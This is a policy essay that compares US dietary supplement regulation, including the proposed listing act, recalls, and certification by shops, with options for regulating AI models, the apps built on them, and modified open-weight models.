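The Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026 would give the FDA its first full list of supplements. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in January, and Representative Maxine Dexter followed with a House version in April. National Law Review's *Senator Reintroduces Dietary Supplement Legislation* (2026) notes that Durbin's attempts in 2022 and 2024 failed. Most cosmetics companies have had to list their products with the FDA since 2024, but supplement companies still don't have to.

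The U.S. Senate's bill, the *Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026* (2026), would require the firm named on a supplement's label to send the FDA a copy of the label, the amount of each ingredient, the directions, the warnings and any health claims. Firms would have 18 months to list existing products and would have to list new ones when they go on sale. They would have 30 days to report label changes, and 10 days to name their factories and suppliers if the FDA asked. The public could search most of this information, but not the amounts in proprietary blends.

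A listing would be complete once the firm had filled in every field. Nobody would check the evidence, and the bill gives the FDA no power to require approval. But an unlisted product would be misbranded, so the agency could act against it without proving it was dangerous.

The bill authorises $7.9 million for the first year and $6.6 million for each of the next four. With 80,000 to 100,000 products on the market, $6.6 million is about $66 to $83 per product a year. Firms would have costs too, though they already have most of the information on their labels.

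The Council for Responsible Nutrition (CRN) has sought a register of supplements for more than a decade. It argues in *CRN-Backed Product Listing Proposal Reintroduced* (2026) that a register would help the FDA concentrate on illegal products instead of law-abiding firms. The Natural Products Association calls the bill that would create one a "Trojan Horse". Its head, Daniel Fabricant, cites NMN as an example of how the FDA can threaten a product over a disputed reading of the law rather than over safety, according to WholeFoods Magazine's *Industry Reacts to Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026*. A register would have helped officials find every NMN seller while they considered NMN unlawful. But that is an objection to the rule on NMN, since a register makes any rule easier to enforce, good or bad.

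The American Herbal Products Association, which accepts listing in principle but opposes this bill, doubts that it would do much about hidden drugs. A seller who puts sildenafil in a capsule can list the capsule with a false label. Kapoor and Sharfstein, one of whom is a former senior FDA official, have a partial answer. Today the FDA has to identify the hidden chemical before it can act against such a product, and sellers keep altering the chemical slightly to avoid detection. If every package carried a code linked to a valid registration, a shop could scan it, and officials could remove unregistered products without a laboratory test. A seller who registered falsely would have to give a name and address, which the FDA often lacked when it issued warnings about hidden drugs.

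A federal number might also mislead people. Rep. Dexter's office quotes her as saying that countless patients assume supplements are "vetted for safety". If the number appeared on the bottle, some patients would probably take it as proof that the product had been vetted.

Both versions of the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress acts, and Durbin is retiring. *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms* (Stern, 2026) reports that listing could become contentious in the new Congress.

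China already has a similar registration system for AI. By the end of 2024, its internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 105 apps that call a registered model. These apps must display the name and registration number of the model they use. However, registering a model involves a security assessment that covers political content, so the Chinese system is closer to licensing than Durbin's bill is.

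A register of every altered model would be impractical. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, hosts more than two million, many of which almost nobody uses. A register of products with more than, for example, 100,000 users would be much shorter, but it would miss a dangerous altered model with few users.

### Approval before sale

Approval would go further than listing, because somebody would examine the evidence before people took the product. The main practical obstacle is the number of products. If the FDA reviewed 20 supplements every working day, it would need about 20 years to get through 100,000, even if companies introduced no new ones.

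Kapoor and Sharfstein add that the public doesn't want the FDA to judge whether supplements work. In one survey they cite, only about a quarter of users said they would stop taking a supplement that health authorities called ineffective. In another, four in five people supported letting the government remove unsafe supplements. They therefore propose "access with safety", which would set aside most arguments about benefits. After registration, the FDA would set standard laboratory tests and gain the power to suspend sales during a safety review. It could also restrict a type of claim, such as sexual enhancement, if products making that claim very often contained hidden drugs.

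Suspending sales would have helped with ephedra. But safety and benefit are harder to separate than the plan implies. The 10th Circuit, for example, upheld the ephedra ban by weighing ephedra's risks against its small benefit. A product that does nothing can also hurt someone who takes it instead of getting treatment.

If 10,000 AI apps each needed a new review four times a year because their model had changed, officials would have to do 40,000 reviews annually. Approval is more plausible for a few frontier models, or for apps that offer to diagnose or treat illness, than for every app built on another company's model.

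### Europe, Canada and Australia

Other countries have tried systems stricter than American supplement law but less strict than drug approval. The European Union, for example, reviews health claims. Companies and governments submitted about 44,000 claims, which officials consolidated into roughly 4,600. The EU's food safety agency then assessed roughly 2,750 claims about ordinary body functions and found enough evidence for around one in five. In 2012 the European Commission authorised 222 of them.

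Any company whose product meets the conditions can use an authorised claim, so one review covers the whole market. A seller can say, without running a trial, that calcium is needed for normal bones. The agency rejected the claim that glucosamine maintains joints, so no company can make that claim. But officials put about 2,000 claims about plants on hold in 2010, partly because they disagreed on whether traditional use should count as evidence. Those claims were still unresolved in 2025, and companies could keep using many of them in the meantime.

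Canada has licensed individual products since 2004. Health Canada, the health department, reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness, but accepts traditional use as evidence for some products. In 2015 journalists at the broadcaster CBC submitted pages from a homeopathic reference book as evidence for a children's fever remedy they had invented, and obtained a licence. Federal auditors in 2021 judged the reviews more favourably but criticised the department's oversight of products after licensing. Of the 75 licensed products they examined, 88 percent had misleading advertising. The department also had no routine programme for inspecting factories.

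In Australia, a company can list a low-risk medicine by choosing from permitted ingredients and certifying online that it has evidence for its claims. The regulator reviews some products after they go on sale. A 2011 report by the national audit office found that as many as 90 percent of the reviewed products broke at least one rule, though some breaches were minor labelling errors. Australia has since limited companies to a list of permitted claims. It also offers a higher tier in which officials assess the evidence before sale, but few companies seem to have chosen it.

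Australia's list of permitted ingredients could be adapted for wrappers. An app that used a tested model and kept its safeguards could launch after its maker signed a declaration, while other apps would need more testing. The Australian results suggest that many declarations would be wrong unless officials checked a sample and penalised false ones.

### Recalls

The FDA has rarely used its power to order food and supplement recalls. According to *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (Food Safety News, 2021), it did so only three times in the first eight years. Its first actual order came in April 2018, against Triangle Pharmanaturals, whose kratom products had tested positive for salmonella. The company hadn't responded to a request for a voluntary recall (Kaur and Ellison, *FDA Issues First Mandatory Recall Order*, 2018).

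The number of recall orders understates the value of the power to issue them, because the threat of an order can be enough to get a product recalled. The maker of OxyElite Pro recalled it three days after the FDA's letter. The physicians want the agency to be able to order a recall without first giving the company a chance to do it voluntarily, and the American Medical Association's *Dietary supplements market* records the association's support for recall powers over supplements that contain drugs. Skipping the voluntary stage would have saved only three days with OxyElite Pro, but could save more with a company that ignores the FDA's letters.

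A bigger problem is that recalled products return to the market. GBH's *Banned drugs still turning up in weight loss supplements* (2014) reports that researchers started with 274 supplements that companies had recalled between 2009 and 2012, and tested 27 that were still on sale. Two-thirds of the 27 contained banned ingredients. HealthDay's *Recalled Supplements Linger on U.S. Store Shelves* (2014) mistakenly applies that share to all recalled supplements, but the 18 found to contain banned ingredients are only about 7 percent of the 274. The researchers bought the products an average of 34 months after the recall, so old stock probably doesn't explain all 18 cases.

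Banned drugs were present in 11 of 13 sports supplements, six of nine weight-loss products and one of five sexual enhancement products, according to Long's *Researchers Find Banned Substances in Recalled Weight-Loss, Sports Supplements* (2014). In *CRN Decries JAMA for Exaggerating Extent of Findings in New Study* (2014), the Council for Responsible Nutrition accused JAMA of exaggerating but agreed that the findings showed a weakness in enforcement.

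The EU's AI Act lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California's and New York's frontier laws don't include this power. Such an order would work far better against a hosted chatbot than against published weights. Orders against small apps would probably have the same weakness as supplement recalls, because a developer can relaunch an app under another name. A register of owners would make relaunching harder.

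### Certification and checks by shops

Independent organisations such as ConsumerLab.com, NSF International and US Pharmacopeia test supplements and let makers display a seal if they pass, according to *Clinical Implications of Herbal Supplements in Conventional Medical Practice*. A seal usually means that the bottle contains what the label lists and is free of certain contaminants, but it doesn't mean that the product works.

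A 2022 study in *JAMA Network Open* shows why such tests are useful. Researchers bought 30 immune-support supplements on Amazon, all rated at least four stars by customers, and found inaccurate labels on 17. None of the 30 had an independent certification seal, so the study can't show how much certification helps. Careful companies are also the most likely to apply for certification, while a company hiding Viagra in its capsules won't apply.

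Shops can solve that problem by refusing to stock untested products. In 2019, the pharmacy chain CVS began requiring outside tests of all the supplements it sells. About 7 percent of more than 1,400 products failed, and their makers had to correct the label or have the product dropped. Because the tests covered every supplement CVS sold, this failure rate is better evidence than studies of products that already looked suspicious.

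Amazon has a harder job because it sells for so many outside companies. In December 2023 the FDA warned Amazon about "energy" supplements containing undeclared sildenafil and tadalafil, both erection drugs. In April 2024 Amazon began requiring supplement sellers to have their products verified by outside testing organisations. There is little independent evidence on whether this has worked. Sellers pay for the tests, which cost a small brand more per bottle than a large one.

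Shops can also act before regulators do. GNC, a large supplement chain, stopped selling ephedra in mid-2003, about nine months before the federal ban took effect. But shops earn money from what they stock, and GNC had sold ephedra through years of warnings. In 2015, GNC promised to use DNA tests on its own herbal products as part of an agreement with New York's attorney general.

The closest AI equivalent to certification is an outside audit of a company's controls, as in the White House accord. Such an audit is more like inspecting a supplement factory than testing a capsule. A certifier could also test the product itself, checking whether a companion app runs on the model its developer claims and responds safely to users in crisis. The certificate would have to specify the model version and expire when that version changed.

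### App stores and model hosts

Apple and Google control most app distribution on phones, so they could check more of the market than any supplement shop can. They already set some rules for wrappers. In November 2025 Apple began requiring apps to tell users and get their permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. App stores could also require apps to name the underlying model and provide a contact for complaints, and require companion apps to submit test results.

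Voluntary checks have gaps, though. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported dozens of "nudify" apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, and each company then removed some of them. Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires app stores to verify users' ages and get parents' consent for children's downloads. A law requiring app stores to check chatbots could build on Utah's, but it would give Apple and Google more power over smaller AI companies that compete with them. It also wouldn't cover chatbots that people use through a web browser.

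Rules could also apply to model hosts, but if only one host bans a model, users can upload it to another. In May 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to ban models made to depict real people. Two months later 404 Media, a technology news site, found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban may still have reduced casual use, but a duty that covered all the large hosts would have left users fewer places to upload the models.

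### Duties on those who build models and those who alter them

The remaining AI proposals would change who frontier rules cover. The table shows how they would apply to the four products compared earlier, from a laboratory's own chat app to an anonymous copy with its refusals removed.

| Proposal | Laboratory's app | Companion app | Fine-tuned model | Anonymous copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on original developers | Yes | Indirectly, through the supplier's checks | Only through tests of the original | Only through tests of the original |
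| Duties on those who alter models | Not needed | Depends on how much it adds | Yes, above some threshold | In theory, but nobody to pursue |
| Rules for large companies | Yes | No | Only if the company is large | No |
| Review of open-weight models | Not needed | No | Covers the original | Covers the original, and hosts could remove copies |

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the fullest comparison of the first two approaches in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). They define a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's model, including by "scaffolding", which means adding programs that organise the model's reasoning or let it act by itself. Their study doesn't cover businesses that use a model unchanged, which excludes many simple wrappers.

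Rules could require the original developer to test how much others might increase the model's dangers, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, and cut off those who remove safeguards. The developer could also cap fine-tuning at, for example, 10 percent of the computing power used to train the original model, or leave a "buffer" by preparing for a somewhat more capable model than the one it releases. These duties would strengthen the weak checks that the AI toy tests exposed.

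But Williams and colleagues concede that many such duties are impractical for open models. Strict duties could also lead developers to forbid harmless changes or store customers' chats for longer. And a company could avoid a rule by having a subsidiary do the forbidden training, unless the law made whoever ultimately controls the work responsible for it.

Direct duties on downstream developers would let a regulator act against whoever made the dangerous change. The researchers would impose these duties only if the change was likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and regulating that developer would meaningfully reduce the risk. The duties could include registering, updating the model's documentation, retesting it, restoring lost safeguards and reporting incidents. A small developer might only have to show that its changes stay within the original developer's safety case, which is a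 structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The main difficulty is deciding who is covered. A threshold based on computing power, like the EU's, misses dangerous changes that need little of it. A rule for anyone with "reason to believe" that a change is risky covers those changes, but leaves honest developers unsure whether it applies to them. Downstream developers may also know too little about the original model to notice that they have damaged its safeguards.

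Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance, duties on upstream developers that address later modifications, and monitoring to see whether downstream developers need direct duties too. They found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, so caution about a large new regime makes sense. But if governments also delay the light duties to register and report incidents, officials will have little to monitor. Congress made a similar mistake in 1994 when it called supplement safety problems rare without requiring anyone to report them.

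### Regulating large companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying frontier rules to large companies as a whole. Its sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. Ball later joined the White House science office.

They argue that training compute is a poor sign of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶-operation threshold in a vetoed California bill. Models like it also perform better when given more time to work on an answer, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Companies could argue over whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to make artificial training data, while spending is easier for officials to track.

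Some dangers also come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine several small models into a dangerous system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in the firm can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later, so they think product-by-product rules suit drugs better than frontier AI.

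They also warn against regulating every use. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to jobs, loans and other services. As they read it, an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert.

Under their approach, a large laboratory couldn't avoid the rules by releasing a powerful model that took little computing power to train, but more small companies would fall outside the rules. They accept this because they are concerned with new dangers from the most advanced systems, and they don't claim that company-based rules should be the only ones. In the supplement market, a test based on company size could have covered Metabolife, but not the small sellers of capsules with hidden drugs.

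The main question is whether danger stays with the companies that spend the most. As costs fall, a firm spending well under $1 billion will be able to build what only the largest laboratories can build today. Its model may be far behind the frontier by then, but the existence of better models won't make any instructions it gives for making a virus less dangerous.

### Reviewing open-weight models

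MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the federal review to include open-weight models. He also wants Congress to make such reviews mandatory and ban models that fail. Three objections are that nobody could enforce a ban, that it would weaken competition, and that foreign developers would ignore it.

Critics say enforcement would be hard because published weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A ban would push a dangerous model underground, as happens with stolen credit cards. Like any takedown, a ban would do more to prevent accidents and casual misuse than to stop a determined attacker.

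The competition objection has already influenced policy. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, because businesses can adapt them cheaply to specialised work. But a review would be less restrictive than a ban, and its cost would depend on its design. A thirty-day review would matter little to Meta but more to a start-up with a few months of cash. Officials could pay for the tests and review only models near the frontier, which would spare nearly all small developers.

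Foreign supply is the hardest problem. MacCarthy would make compliance a condition of access to the US market and seek China's cooperation, starting with safety talks that were due to begin in September. The risk of losing the US market may not persuade a developer that gives its model away, though it would matter to one that also sells a hosted version. If Chinese developers refused to comply, American start-ups would lose access to models they now use, but attackers abroad could still use them.

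Officials don't need an agreement to begin testing a model that anyone can download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Such tests come after release, so they can't prevent publication, but officials can still use them to warn hosts and businesses about a model that has been out for only a few days.

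### The case for leaving small developers alone

Some people oppose adding rules for small developers because compliance has fixed costs, which hurt small firms most. A $100,000 safety assessment costs 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in $500,000. Firms that can't afford it may close or ignore the rule, leaving the market to the largest companies. Most small apps are also unlikely to hurt anyone, and regulators have few staff with the skills to examine them.

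Under this approach, consumer protection law would deal with false claims, and criminal law with fraud and sexual images of children. Liability law would deal with carelessness. Williams and colleagues note that liability law can cover dangers nobody foresaw and imposes costs only when harm occurs. In the supplement market, lawsuits seem to have pushed firms to report more injuries, and Metabolife filed for bankruptcy in 2005 while facing many ephedra claims.

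That example also shows the limits of liability. The lawsuits came after people were hurt, and a bankrupt company can't fully compensate everyone. Suppose a small app firm with $200,000 in assets and no insurance causes $5 million of harm. It can pay at most 4 percent, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much less reason to be careful than it gives a large company. Lawmakers could require insurance, and insurers might then ask for safety tests that aren't legally required, but an anonymous uploader would have no insurance or assets to pay claims.

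A family would also have difficulty proving its case, because it would have to show that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm, while the company held most of the evidence. In September 2025 Durbin and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a federal product liability law for AI. The EU has already passed a product liability law that covers software and is due to apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. Under the EU law, courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence and, in some complex cases, presume that a product was defective. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control will count as its manufacturer, regardless of how much computing power the modification took. But the law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it won't cover most hobbyists who upload altered models.
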